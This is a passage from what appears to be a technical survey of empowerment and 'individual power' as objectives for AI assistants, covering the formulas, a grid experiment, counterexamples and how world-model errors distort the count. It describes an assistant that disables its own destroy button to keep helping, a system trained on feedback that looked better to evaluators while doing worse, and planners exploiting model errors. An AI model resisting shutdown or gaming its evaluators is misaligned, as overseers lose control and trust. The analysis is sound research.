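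The axioms settle less about capability itself. They allow a whole class of recursions, and the researchers chose the simplest.

Several of the axioms are open to dispute. If the names of goals don't matter, being able to see a doctor counts the same as being able to have a blue fence, and a choice of 12 fence colours counts as 12 goals. Independence is doubtful when one option can replace another. Someone with no hospital in reach might prefer access to a hospital over access to a library, but prefer the library if they could already reach another hospital, and the axiom rules out this change.

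A preference for reliability can also favour having less choice. When $\zeta = 2$, someone with a 50% chance of attaining each of two goals has −1 bit, while someone who is certain to attain the first goal and can never attain the second has 0 bits. If nobody knows which goal the person has, their average chance of success is 50% in both cases, but they can attain the second goal only in the first case. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow $\zeta = 1$, which gives the two cases the same score.

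The proof of additivity assumes that the capability for two unrelated goals together is the product of the separate capabilities, but this fails with discounting. If each goal takes 100 steps and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, each capability is 0.37. A person who pursues both at once still needs only 100 steps, so the joint capability is also 0.37, while the product is 0.13. The bits therefore don't add up exactly unless the discounting is negligible.

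### How many options to offer

Empowerment never falls when a person gains another option, even if the list is too long to use. To account for this, Heitzig and Potham assume that people make random errors according to the same $\beta$ rule as in the theorem about reward, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. If one item on a menu of $k$ is what the person wants (value 1) and the others are not (value 0), the chance of choosing correctly is

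$$\frac{e^\beta}{e^\beta + k - 1}.$$

With each item counted as a possible goal, the table shows what happens when $\beta = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$.

| Items on the menu | Chance of choosing correctly | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.63 |
| 6 | 60% | 1.09 |
| 20 | 28% | 0.65 |
| 100 | 7% | −1.05 |

The best menu size is approximately $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$, or about six items here. This is more sensible than an endless menu, but the person would still get the wrong item 40% of the time. With $\zeta = 2$, that share approaches one half as $\beta$ increases, because the assistant keeps adding items as the person gets better at choosing. A higher $\zeta$ gives shorter menus. At $\zeta = 3$, the best menu has three items and the person chooses correctly 79% of the time.

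The result is also very sensitive to $\beta$. The 2025 paper suggests values from about 3 to 7, based on error rates between 0.1% and 5%. Across that range, the recommended menu would vary from 19 items to about 1,100.

Another example in the paper shows why the person's knowledge matters. An assistant can do task A or task B, and the person wants one of them. If the assistant just does A, the person can attain one goal and has 0 bits of power. If it offers two unlabelled buttons, the person can only guess, so each goal has a capability of 0.5 and the total power is −1 bit. If it labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a reliable person has 1 bit. An assistant that maximises individual power therefore has a reason to explain what it will do. The person's empowerment, by contrast, is 1 bit with or without the labels.

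The same calculation can count against offering a choice to a less reliable person. If the person presses the right labelled button with probability $p$, the effective number of goals is $2p^2$. This is less than 1 when $p$ is below about 71%, and the assistant then scores higher by doing task A without asking. Someone who would get what they want two times in three might reasonably object to losing the choice.

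### Asking for confirmation

The same reasoning tells an assistant when to check an order before carrying it out. Suppose a person wants A or B and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. The assistant acts only after receiving the same order $k$ times in a row, and starts again if the answers differ. With an error rate of $\epsilon$, the person's capability for either goal is

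$$\frac{\gamma_h^k (1-\epsilon)^k}{1 - \gamma_h^k\big(1 - (1-\epsilon)^k - \epsilon^k\big)}.$$

The numerator covers success in the first round, and the denominator accounts for any restarts. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma_h = 0.99$, the capability is 0.891 for one order, 0.964 for two and 0.958 for three. The best rule is to require two orders in all, so the assistant asks for confirmation once. The 2025 paper recommended three orders because it left out the discount for the successful round. For a less patient person, with $\gamma_h = 0.9$, a single order is best.

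The calculation depends on errors being independent. A slip of the finger probably won't happen twice, but a person who has misunderstood the question will confirm the wrong answer as readily as they gave it, so confirmation takes time without improving the result.

The example also assumes that the assistant cares only about the person's present power. If it also cares about later power, it has another reason to ask, because an irreversible action ends the person's ability to choose. Heitzig and Potham expect such an assistant to ask more often but eventually obey, since a person whose orders are never carried out has no power over the result. Still, some of the extra questions would serve to postpone the action rather than to catch mistakes.

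### Many people over a long time

An assistant that affects several people has to weigh one person's power against another's. The revised theory combines them as

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)},$$

where $\xi$ (xi) sets how strongly the total favours people with little power. With $\xi = 1$, taking away one person's last choice between two goals is never worth any gain to one other person who already has at least two. The protection is weaker in a larger group. If three people have two goals each, reducing one of them to a single goal increases the total if the other two each end up with more than four. A higher $\xi$ prevents this, and the researchers acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may already seem extreme.

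Each additional person with finite power also lowers the formula's total, because the sum has a term for each person. The papers treat the set of people as fixed and mention population ethics as a problem for very large applications.

Time and uncertainty enter in two steps. The first adds up a penalty $D$, which is larger when people have less power, over the present moment $t$ and every later step:

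$$D = \sum_{k=0,1,2,\ldots} \gamma_r^{k}\; 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}.$$

The second averages over the possible futures and converts the result back into bits:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 E\big[D^{\rho}\big].$$

Here $\gamma_r$ discounts later power, $\eta$ penalises unevenness over time, and $\rho$ penalises uncertainty. For one person at one moment, with $\xi$, $\eta$ and $\rho$ all equal to 1, a guaranteed 2 bits counts as 2, while an equal chance of 1 or 3 bits counts as 1.68.

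Aiming to increase people's long-term power gives the assistant a reason to protect itself if they can do more with its help. In one calculation, a person can attain 100 goals with the assistant's help, and at each step has a 1% chance of pressing a pause button and a 1% chance of pressing a destroy button. The assistant leaves the pause button working unless the person could attain almost nothing alone. It disables the destroy button even if the person could attain 99 of the 100 goals alone, because the loss would be permanent. If the chance of destruction is 0.1%, it leaves both buttons working only if the person could attain at least about 92 goals alone.

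### Why the assistant maximises only softly

The assistant takes action $a$ with probability proportional to $2^{\beta_r Q_r(s,a)}$, where $Q_r(s,a)$ is the long-term power, in bits, that it expects after that action. It therefore doesn't always take the action with the highest expected score. The researchers keep $\beta_r$ finite because the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power and the world model may be wrong, so an exceptionally high score may be due to an error. A finite $\beta_r$ also lets the assistant explore and improve its model.

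The drawback is that the assistant sometimes takes actions it expects to be harmful. With $\beta_r = 5$, an action that scores 1 bit less than the only alternative still has a 1 in 33 chance of being taken. Over 100 such choices, the assistant has about a 95% chance of taking the worse action at least once. Heitzig and Potham recognise this problem in an example where some switches would destroy the world. They suggest that the assistant plan as if it might make many mistakes later, but use a higher $\beta_r$ when it acts.

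### Backward induction and learning

In a small model where no state can recur, a computer can calculate everything by backward induction. It starts with the final states, where each goal is either attained or not. For each earlier state it then works out, in order:

1. how the person would act for each goal;
2. the long-term power that each of the assistant's actions would lead to, and so how likely the assistant is to take it;
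3. the person's capability for each goal, given the behaviour of both;
4. individual power, and the total across people and time.

The first step could be circular, because people act on what they expect the assistant to do. In the 2025 version, the modelled person assumes that the assistant will take the worst action it hasn't ruled out. The person's behaviour then depends only on the assistant's commitments, so the computer can calculate it first.

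The method needs a capability value for every combination of person, state and goal. If every state is also a goal, that is as many values per person as exact relative reachability requires. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* gives a shortcut for tree-like worlds, where only one path leads to each state. If every state is a goal and the person pursues it one step at a time, a single recursion computes individual power without a separate sum over goals. In other worlds, the same recursion counts every route to a state as a separate goal, much like the earlier path-based version of empowerment.

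For larger models, the 2025 paper proposes reinforcement learning in two phases. In the first, the computer simulates each person pursuing each goal and learns how they would act. In the second, it keeps this behaviour fixed and draws new goals at random while the assistant and the simulated people interact. It learns the capabilities, individual power and the assistant's policy together from these runs.

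The researchers expect the first phase to converge reliably but are less sure of the second, because the assistant's policy affects people's capabilities, which determine its reward, which changes its policy. In worlds where states can recur, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, a person who expects to keep acting well has more reason to act well now, so an optimistic and a pessimistic description of the same person can both satisfy the equations.

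To estimate the sum by random sampling, the computer multiplies the result for one random goal by the number of goals. If a person can attain 10 goals out of a million, this estimate is a million in one of every 100,000 draws on average, and zero in the rest. The estimate is correct on average, but the average takes a great many draws to become steady. Noise in the estimated capabilities also biases the result upwards when $\zeta = 2$. If the true capability is 0.5 and the estimate is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the average of the squares is 0.5 instead of 0.25.

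### The locked-door experiment

Heitzig and Potham tested the two-phase method in a small grid with one robot and one simulated person. The person wanted to reach a green square behind a locked door but could not open it. The robot did not know this goal, and its goal family included every open cell. The main settings were $\zeta = 2$, $\xi = 1$, $\eta = 1.1$ and $\beta_r = 5$, with discount factors of 0.99. The grid was small enough that the estimates fit in a table, so the method did not need a neural network.

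In all five training runs, with different random seeds, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that the method can produce a useful sequence of actions without rewarding any of the steps. Moving aside is the most encouraging part, because the person would have been stuck if the robot had stayed in the doorway.

The experiment doesn't show that individual power works better than simpler measures, because the paper doesn't compare the robot with any other method. When every cell is a goal and movement is reliable, individual power is close to the logarithm of the number of cells the person can reach, apart from the effects of discounting and mistakes. Empowerment with a long enough horizon is the same logarithm, so an assistant maximising it would also have a reason to open the door. The new formulas matter most when there is more than one person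 or when options differ in reliability, and the experiment tested neither case. The paper also doesn't compare the learned power values with exact ones, although the grid was probably small enough to compute them.

The 2025 paper describes a version with neural networks for larger worlds but reports no results from it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* announces a companion paper on scalable estimation and empirical tests, which does not appear to be public as of early November 2026. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, including Heitzig, mention a different companion manuscript about how an AI system behaves when it maximises each measure.

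### What the assistant must be given

To calculate individual power, an assistant needs three things:

- a world model, with the available actions and the probability of each result;
- a goal family in which every state belongs to at least one goal;
- a human model that describes how each person would act for each of those goals.

Empowerment requires only the first. The goal family has to be chosen carefully, since even a world with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states. Heitzig and Potham hope to get this family from what language models have learned about people's goals in general, without data on any one person. Requiring the goals to cover every state keeps the logarithm finite. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop this requirement, so in their version a person who can attain none of the listed goals has a power of minus infinity.

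The human model has to cover mistakes, habits and expectations about other people, including social norms. In the 2025 version, a person acts from habit part of the time and otherwise chooses with the $\beta$ rule. Because $\beta$ can vary with the situation, an assistant has a reason to create conditions in which people think clearly. The researchers warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate models, particularly of human behaviour.

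The model must also predict how people would pursue goals they have never pursued before. Suppose a tenant who has never been to court receives an eviction notice. To calculate their capability to keep the flat, the assistant has to predict whether they would find a lawyer, meet the deadlines and attend the hearing. If the model predicts that they would miss a deadline, the calculated capability is close to zero, and the assistant has almost no reason to protect their access to the court.

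## When an accurate count misses what people want

An assistant with a perfect world model could calculate a person's empowerment exactly and still choose the wrong situation for them, because empowerment counts every difference the person can make, including those nobody cares about. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compare empowerment with individual power, which counts attainable goals, and construct worlds where the two measures rank situations in opposite order. Ji and colleagues ask whether an agent with a lot of influence will do well at a task it only learns about later, and find a guarantee for only some worlds.

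### From attainable goals to influence

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures through a third, goal revelation. Imagine an observer who knows that a person has one of $N$ goals, each equally likely, and who then watches what happens. Goal revelation is the number of bits the observer learns about the goal on average. If $G$ is the goal and $S$ is the whole sequence of states, it is the mutual information $I(G;S)$. The main theorem places it in a chain:

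$$B \;\le\; I(G;S) \;\le\; I(A \to S) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}.$$

On the right, $\mathcal{E}$ is closed-loop empowerment, a maximum over all ways of acting, so the influence of the person's real behaviour, $I(A \to S)$, can't exceed it. A goal affects the world only through the person's actions, so the states can't carry more information about the goal than $I(A \to S)$. Any gap between these two quantities comes from variation in the person's actions that the goal doesn't explain, such as experimenting.

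The floor $B$ comes from individual power, $I_h$. If the person would attain most of the goals they might pursue, the observer can guess that the goal was whatever the person attained, and will usually be right. The share of correct guesses is at least $c = 2^{I_h}/N$, and a standard result called Fano's inequality turns this into bits:

$$B = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no doubt, as in the two-button example. If $c$ is below $1/N$, the floor is zero. The formula assumes that no sequence of states attains two of the goals at once.

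In the example with two buttons that each work 90% of the time, let the goals be a red lamp and a green lamp. With $\zeta = 1$ and no discounting, $c$ is 0.9 and all four quantities in the chain equal 0.53 bits. Individual power itself is $\log_2 1.8$, or 0.85 bits, which is more than the empowerment, so only the floor belongs in the chain. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* proves that individual power is always at least as large as empowerment in one-step worlds where every outcome is a goal, $\zeta$ is 1 and the person never makes mistakes.

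Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that a language model, Claude, did the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction. But the proof relies on established theorems, and both counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### Seven switches and four rooms

In the first counterexample, a person stands in a hall with doors to four rooms, and their goal is to enter one of them. The hall also has a board of seven switches that are irrelevant to any goal. At each of three steps, the person can try a door, flip a switch or wait, and once they enter a room they stay there. A robot can make either the doors or the switches work, but not both.

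If the robot chooses the board, each step has eight possible results, because the person can flip one of seven switches or leave everything as it is. Trying a locked door has the same effect as waiting. Three steps give $8^3 = 512$ sequences of results, or 9 bits. If the robot chooses the doors, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall, which gives only 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits.

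| | Switches work | Doors work |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 9 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Influence realised by someone trying to enter a room | 0 | 2 bits |
| Goal revelation | 0 | 2 bits |
| Chance of attaining each goal | 0 | 100% |

A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore lock the doors. Closed-loop empowerment counts whole paths, which explains part of the gap, but counting only final states gives the same ranking. The person can reach 64 patterns on the board (6 bits) but only five locations (2.32 bits).

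If we count paths, even a board with only two switches gives more options than the doors over three steps, with 27 sequences compared to 13. Most real places contain many more features that someone could change but has no reason to. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a room that people want clean, though they don't care where each particle of dust lies.

The researchers say this problem also affects assistants trained with methods such as ESR, which ignore goals but measure effective empowerment. But their own example suggests that it depends on what the person does. Someone who keeps trying the locked doors realises no influence, so an assistant that measured what the person actually did would prefer to unlock the doors. Its preference would change only if the person gave up on the rooms and started playing with the switches, which could raise their realised influence to up to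 9 bits.

### A drinks machine with crossed wires

Goal revelation passes this first test because it can't exceed $\log_2 N$, however many switches there are. But it measures whether an observer can tell which goal the person had, which may be possible even if the person never attains it.

A drinks machine has one button for tea and one for coffee. It delivers the right drink 90% of the time and nothing otherwise, and the customer is equally likely to want either drink. An observer learns what the customer wanted when a drink appears and learns nothing otherwise, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If a technician crosses the wires so that each button delivers the other drink, an observer who knows about the wiring can still identify the goal 90% of the time, and goal revelation remains 0.9 bits. But a customer who presses the same buttons as before now never gets the right drink. The floor falls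 from 0.53 bits to zero, and individual power, in the version that doesn't include a goal the person has already attained, falls to minus infinity.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that this happens in general. Swapping the results of pursuing different goals leaves goal revelation unchanged, but makes every goal whose result changed unattainable. The machine's empowerment is also 0.9 bits with either wiring, because mutual information depends on how well outcomes distinguish actions, not on which outcome follows which action. This is harmless in skill learning, where an agent that invents 30 skills can number them in any order, but it matters to a customer who wants tea and gets coffee.

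The proof assumes that the person's behaviour stays the same, but most customers who got coffee instead of tea would try the other button next time, which would restore their 90% chance of success. The failure is therefore most serious when people choose only once and so can't learn from a mistake, or when there are too many controls to relearn.

### Permuted keys

Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022), in *First Contact*, had already made this point about keyboards. If someone rearranges the keys at random, every key still produces its own character, so the information from the key to the next state is unchanged, but the keyboard is much harder to use. The researchers wanted to train interfaces for people who control a device through signals such as gaze or hand movements, without knowing what the people are trying to do. They assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface confuses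 them. They therefore added a second term, the information between the current state $S$ and the command $X$:

$$I(S;X) + I(X;S' \mid S) = H(X) - H(X \mid S,S').$$

The first term is high if the situation makes the command predictable, and the second is high if the command affects the next state $S'$.

However, the sum doesn't solve the keyboard example. On a reliable keyboard, the typed character always shows which key the person pressed, so $H(X \mid S,S')$ is zero and the score is $H(X)$, the variety of keys pressed. The letters of ordinary English have an entropy of about 4.2 bits. Someone confused enough to hit 26 keys at random would produce 4.7 bits, so the scrambled keyboard would score higher. Confusion lowers the first term but raises the second by the same amount.

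The method still worked in a small experiment. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse while the interface rotated their movements by some angle. The system measured the score over 10 attempts, tried another angle, and repeated this up to 30 times. In under half an hour it found interfaces that worked much better than random ones, and the score had a rank correlation of 0.87 with actual performance. The method may have worked because confused users got stuck at the edges of the screen, where their commands had no effect, or because the briefly trained estimator could detect only simple relations.

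The system usually ended up with either a normal mouse or one that moved the cursor in exactly the opposite direction. People adapted easily to the reversed mouse, even though it is a scrambled interface. This supports the view that a simple, consistent swap does little lasting harm.

Reddy and colleagues also applied the score to recordings from earlier studies. In one set from Lunar Lander, the score had a strong negative correlation with success. The assistant had prevented crashes by ignoring many of the player's commands, which reduced the player's influence over the next moment but increased it later. When the researchers measured influence over the final state instead, the correlation became positive. They could detect the problem because they had the true success rates. They say that choosing how far ahead to measure generally requires prior knowledge of when the user wants their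 commands to take effect.

### Agreement in random worlds

These counterexamples show that the measures can disagree, but not how often. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore simulated 1,000 random worlds with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, and each led to one of five outcomes with randomly chosen probabilities. Each outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to reach it.

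The chain held in all 50,000 states, as the theorem requires. On average, empowerment was 0.59 bits, goal revelation 0.50 and the floor 0.27. The same state scored highest on both empowerment and goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds, and on both goal revelation and the floor in 41.8%.

The paper compares this to a coin flip, which understates the agreement, since two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time. Many of the disagreements were also minor. The state with the highest goal revelation was, on average, at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. The reported rank correlation implies that empowerment and the floor put two states in the same order about 79% of the time. Empowerment and individual power agree equally often, because the floor ranks these states exactly as individual power does.

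But the researchers call this setting favourable to agreement. Every outcome is a goal, unlike on the board of switches, and each goal matches its own outcome, so there are no crossed wires. Adding outcomes that aren't goals, or crossed wires, could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. Agreement also fell as the worlds grew. Empowerment and goal revelation ordered about 93% of pairs the same way with four actions and three outcomes, but 85% with 12 actions and eight outcomes. The simulation therefore gives little idea of how often the measures would agree in a home or an office, where most of what a person can change is irrelevant to their goals.

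### Influence and tasks that arrive later

A defender of empowerment could reply that nobody knows in advance which features will matter. Ji and colleagues test this mathematically. In their setup, an agent in some state has a set of skills, learns a reward for every state, and then picks the skill with the highest expected reward. Let $J$ be its average reward over all possible tasks.

Their positive result is for worlds with a finite number of states and evenly spread rewards. Each state's reward is an independent draw from a normal distribution with a mean of zero, and the variance is the same for every state and equal to the number of states. An agent with only one skill would get zero on average. For any set of skills with an effective empowerment of $I$ nats,

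$$J \ge \frac{I}{c\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.5\,I,$$

where $c$ is now a constant of about 0.8. Unlike the theorem behind ESR, this result doesn't need an endless horizon or a model of how people make mistakes. It does assume that the agent picks the best skill every time.

If an agent can reliably reach either of two destinations, it has 0.69 nats of influence, and the theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.34. The actual average, leaving out the starting state, is 0.80. With 100 destinations, the guarantee is 2.3 and the actual average is about 25. The bound holds in both cases, but it becomes looser as the number of options grows.

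A state that gives an agent more influence over where it ends up doesn't always give it a higher average reward. For example, one state might give reliable access to two destinations, while another gives access to three but takes the agent to the one it chooses only 80% of the time and to each of the others 10% of the time. The first state has 1 bit of influence and the second has 0.66. But if each destination's reward is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the agent aims for the highest, it gets 0.56 on average from the first state and 0.59 from the second. Ji and colleagues use a similar example with a success rate of 77%, but their second state comes out ahead only because they scale rewards up when there are more destinations. On a common scale, it would average 0.55. Their conclusion is still correct, since the second state does come out ahead on a common scale when the success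 rate is 80%.

In continuous worlds the guarantee fails completely. An agent may have $K$ skills, each of which takes it immediately to a different destination, where it stays. With a discount factor of $\gamma$, its influence is $\gamma \log_2 K$ bits, even if all the destinations lie in a tiny region. For example, suppose a person can set down a cup at any of 1,024 points, all within a millimetre of the same spot. With $\gamma = 0.99$, they have 9.9 bits of influence. If the cup's value changes by at most 1 per metre moved, the best and worst points differ by less than 0.002. Adding more points in the same space can increase the influence without limit, but the benefit stays just as small.

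This construction assumes that value changes gradually with distance. That is reasonable for a cup on a table, but a key that is a millimetre out of place may not open the lock. The earlier methods for continuous worlds add noise to the model, which would merge the points on the table, but the same amount might also merge a working key with a useless one.

Uneven rewards can weaken or remove the guarantee, even in a finite world. Ji and colleagues show that the lower bound shrinks as the variance of the least variable pattern of rewards falls. If one pattern has a hundredth of the usual variance, the guarantee falls to a tenth of its usual value. If one pattern doesn't vary, the guarantee is zero, although the agent may still do well if it controls the things that matter.

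They also construct a case where the measure does badly. An agent can choose among $K$ destinations, but the possible rewards differ only in ways its choices can't affect. In the simplest case, all the destinations are worth the same. A hospital patient who could choose any of 1,000 colours for their room would have almost 10 bits of influence, but if they cared only about their test results, none of those choices would help them.

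### Counting only what matters

The assistant could count only the outcomes people care about. This works for the board of switches. If an outcome is the room where the person ends up, the board scores zero and the working doors score 2.32 bits. This also requires less knowledge than goal inference, because the assistant doesn't have to know which room the person wants.

The assistant has to know that the board of switches is irrelevant, and it can't learn this from the transition probabilities. A switch on the board and a switch on a ventilator may both have two positions and respond equally reliably, but people care more about what the ventilator switch does. For continuous outcomes, the assistant also needs to know how large a difference must be to matter, which may be a millimetre for a key and several centimetres for a cup. When rewards are uneven, it also needs weights, because a choice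 between two treatments can matter more than a choice among 1,000 colours.

Even a perfect list of outcomes doesn't help with the drinks machine, because people care about both tea and coffee. To detect the crossed wires, the assistant must know which drink fulfils which goal and predict which button a person would press to get it. Individual power falls when the technician crosses the wires because its goal family includes the first kind of information and its human model includes the second.

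The formula for individual power isn't enough by itself. The hall, rooms and board together have 640 possible states. If each state were a separate goal, then ignoring discounting, a reliable person could attain 64 goals with the board (6 bits of individual power) and five with the doors (2.32 bits), so the assistant would again lock the doors.

But the goals can be broader than single states. The goal "be in the hall", whatever the board shows, covers 128 states. If a language model wrote the list of goals, as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests, the list would probably include entering a kitchen but not setting the third switch up and the others down. That list would work for most people in the hall, but not for an electrician who had come to test the board.

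## How errors in the AI's world model distort the count

Outside toy grids, an assistant has to calculate a person's influence from a model that is partly wrong. Errors in the model's probabilities, its list of outcomes or its description of the person can make the count too high or too low. Learned lower bounds are also loose, which can mislead an assistant even when its model is correct.

### Wrong probabilities

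Suppose the assistant's model gives each of the two lamp buttons a 90% chance of working. The assistant then calculates that the person has 0.53 bits of influence over the lamp. If each button really works 60% of the time, the person has 0.03 bits, which is almost no influence. An assistant choosing between this panel and one that really gives 0.4 bits would pick the wrong one.

Small errors in a model's estimate of each step can produce an error this large. Suppose pressing a button starts a chain of ten steps, all of which have to go right. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole chain succeeds about 60% of the time. A model that estimates 99% for each step would estimate about 90% for the chain.

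The count is also most sensitive to errors about reliable controls, which are often the ones people depend on. If a button works 90% of the time and the model predicts 99%, the count is 0.39 bits too high. The same nine-point error adds only 0.02 bits if the button works 50% of the time and the model predicts 59%.

### Choosing the best-looking plan

Errors that average to zero can still mislead an assistant that compares many plans. Suppose 100 plans are equally good for a person, and the assistant's score for each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits. The highest score is then too high by about 1.25 bits on average, because it belongs to the plan with the largest error. With 10,000 plans, the average overestimate is about 1.93 bits.

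The search also favours unfamiliar plans, because the model's errors on them are larger. Suppose 100 plans are equally good, but 50 have errors of about 0.1 bits and 50 have errors of about 1 bit. The search will almost always pick one from the second group.

This is the statistical side of model exploitation, which means choosing plans that score well because the model is wrong about them. *RENEW* (2026) describes how, in reinforcement learning, a policy that trains inside a learned model can find transitions the model gets wrong and earn high returns that don't carry over to the real environment. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this a central concern for the field.

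*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Two models are exploitable if one ranks policy A above policy B and the other ranks B above A. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, any two models that rank them differently must contain such a reversal, unless one of the models is indifferent between all policies. This remains true if one considers only policies that are close to the best, so discarding the obviously bad plans doesn't help. (The paper also shows that a wrong reward function could have produced the same reversal in a correct model, which bears on whether the specification problem has gone away.)

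The theorem shows that reversals exist, not that they are large or that an optimiser will find them. For their size, the paper derives a safe horizon,

$$H = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the model's largest error in the probability of any event one step ahead, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest acceptable reversal, on a scale where a single step earns at most 1. If the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is no longer than $H$, no policy can beat another by more than $\varepsilon$ in one model and lose to it by more than $\varepsilon$ in the other.

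With $\varepsilon = 1$, the safe horizon is 11 steps for a model whose probabilities are within one percentage point of the truth. The safe horizon is less than three steps for the buttons, where the error is 30 points. At the 100-step horizon that Garg and colleagues used, a guarantee would require probabilities correct to about one part in 10,000.

These are worst-case figures for a finite number of states, and typical errors may do much less damage. But the calculation assumes that both models use the same reward. An assistant that maximises empowerment computes its reward from the model too, so an error can affect both where the assistant expects a plan to lead and how many options it expects the person to have there, and the safe horizon doesn't cover the second effect.

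Some evidence suggests that exploitation can be mild in practice. *Dream-MPC* (2026), which plans by improving action sequences inside a learned model, found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a double-pendulum swing-up task. The comparison covered three training runs with ten test episodes each. The researchers credit a short prediction horizon and replanning at every step, and caution that their models for other tasks may be less accurate. An assistant can also replan, but it can't always use a short horizon, because many losses of options only show up later.

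### Too much detail or too little

Each yes-or-no distinction a person controls can add a bit to the count, so the result depends on how finely the model describes the world. Suppose two models describe the same desk. One records which of four documents is open, and the other also records whether each of ten icons is highlighted. The person's influence is 2 bits in the first model and up to 12 in the second. If the assistant has a detailed model of the study and a rough one of the garden, it will tend to keep people in the study because it counts more options there.

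*VIScore* (2026) reports a related problem in learned models for three control tasks, where empowerment tracked task success less closely above a certain value. The researchers took 32 points in expert behaviour, varied the actions at each point in 64 random ways, and measured how far the predicted futures spread compared with the noise. They converted this spread into empowerment using the Gaussian-channel formula. The correlations between empowerment and success were 0.82 to 0.95 up to that value and 0.31 to 0.44 above it.

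In the Two-Room task, the change came at 59 nats, or 85 bits. Taken literally, this would mean more than $10^{25}$ distinguishable outcomes. Much of the excess probably comes from details in the model's internal representation that don't matter for the task. However, a correlation can also weaken because success rates are already close to their maximum.

Missing detail has the opposite effect, because the model treats whatever it can't predict as noise. Suppose a person can give a colleague any of four orders in Welsh, and the colleague always carries them out. The person has 2 bits of influence. If the assistant's model represents every Welsh sentence as the same action, that one action appears to lead unpredictably to any of four results, and the count is zero. An assistant using this model would calculate that the person loses no influence if the colleague is transferred to another office.

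As *World Models* points out, a model used for control need not reproduce every detail of the world. A warehouse robot can move boxes safely without representing what the workers say, but if the same model is used to count the workers' options, the count will omit everything they can achieve by talking. If a later version of the model represents speech, the count will rise even though the workers' options haven't changed.

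### Options a person cannot find

As with the four-digit door code, capacity includes options that a person may not know how to reach. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes empowerment for an agent that has complete knowledge of how its environment works. This is reasonable for a robot that calculates its own empowerment, because the robot can use the same model to act, but a person cannot look inside the assistant's model. If a phone has 64 useful combinations of settings and its owner knows how to reach four of them, the calculated capacity is 6 bits, but the owner can use only 2.

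Individual power avoids this error by including a model of the person, but that model can be wrong too. In the earlier menu example, a person with $\beta = 2$ does best with about six items. If the assistant assumes that $\beta$ is 5, which is within the range Heitzig and Potham suggest, it offers 147 items.

| | Six items, $\beta = 2$ | 147 items, as the model predicts | 147 items, in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
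| Chance of choosing correctly | 60% | 50% | 5% |
| Individual power (bits) | 1.09 | 5.22 | −1.55 |

The assistant has made the person much worse off while reporting a large gain. The opposite mistake also hurts the person. If $\beta$ is really 3 and the assistant assumes 1, it offers two items, which gives the person 0.86 bits when a menu of 19 would have given 2.40.

Few published studies seem to measure how much harm a wrong human model does, particularly to measures of power. The closest evidence comes from goal inference. In a talk, *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who worked on both AvE and ESR, described a study of tasks where the correct score was known. Training on people's feedback made an AI system look better to human evaluators while its real performance got worse. Dragan recommends that systems stay uncertain about what people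 want, but says this doesn't help if the feedback is systematically biased. Uncertainty about $\beta$ likely has the same limitation. An assistant that considers every value from 3 to 7 will still offer too many items to someone whose true value is 2.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham warn about "convenient" but inaccurate models of humans. They think the world model's level of detail and the choice of possible goals could also lead to "wishful thinking", and they call for independent attempts to break the whole approach.

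Wishful thinking could arise without anyone intending it. Suppose an assistant labels two buttons in legal language and commits to obeying them. In one human model people understand the labels, and in another they guess. If the logs contain few examples of people reading such labels, both models may fit them equally well. As with the labelled and unlabelled buttons earlier, the first model gives 1 bit of individual power and the second gives −1. If any part of training favours models that lead to higher scores, it will select the first, and the assistant will have no reason to write clearer labels. A developer who tries several human models and keeps the one with the best reported results would introduce the same bias.

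Training the world model only to predict, without access to the power score, would remove one cause of this error, but it wouldn't settle which model is right when two models fit the data.

### When the assistant changes its own evidence

An assistant's behaviour affects what people do, which affects the data its next model learns from. Suppose someone cycles to work one day in 10 and drives on the others. The assistant predicts that they will drive, so it warms up the car every morning, and as a result they cycle only one day in 100. Their effective empowerment over how they travel falls from 0.47 bits to 0.08, and the new logs contain few examples of where cycling leads. If the assistant then puts the bicycle in the loft, it will measure almost no loss of empowerment.

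*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* mentions a parallel between this problem and the Lucas critique in economics. A policy based on people's past behaviour can fail because they adapt to the policy. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* accepts that a model used for decisions will sometimes have to make predictions that influence what they predict. It suggests asking the model counterfactual questions as a possible remedy, but doesn't test this.

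New data can correct a model, but only in the states where it is collected. *Rollback* (2026) trains robots partly inside a learned world model and uses their real experience to correct the model in the states they visit. As with pessimistic exploration, an assistant that learned this way would improve its model only of situations it already favours.

### Readings in place of the world

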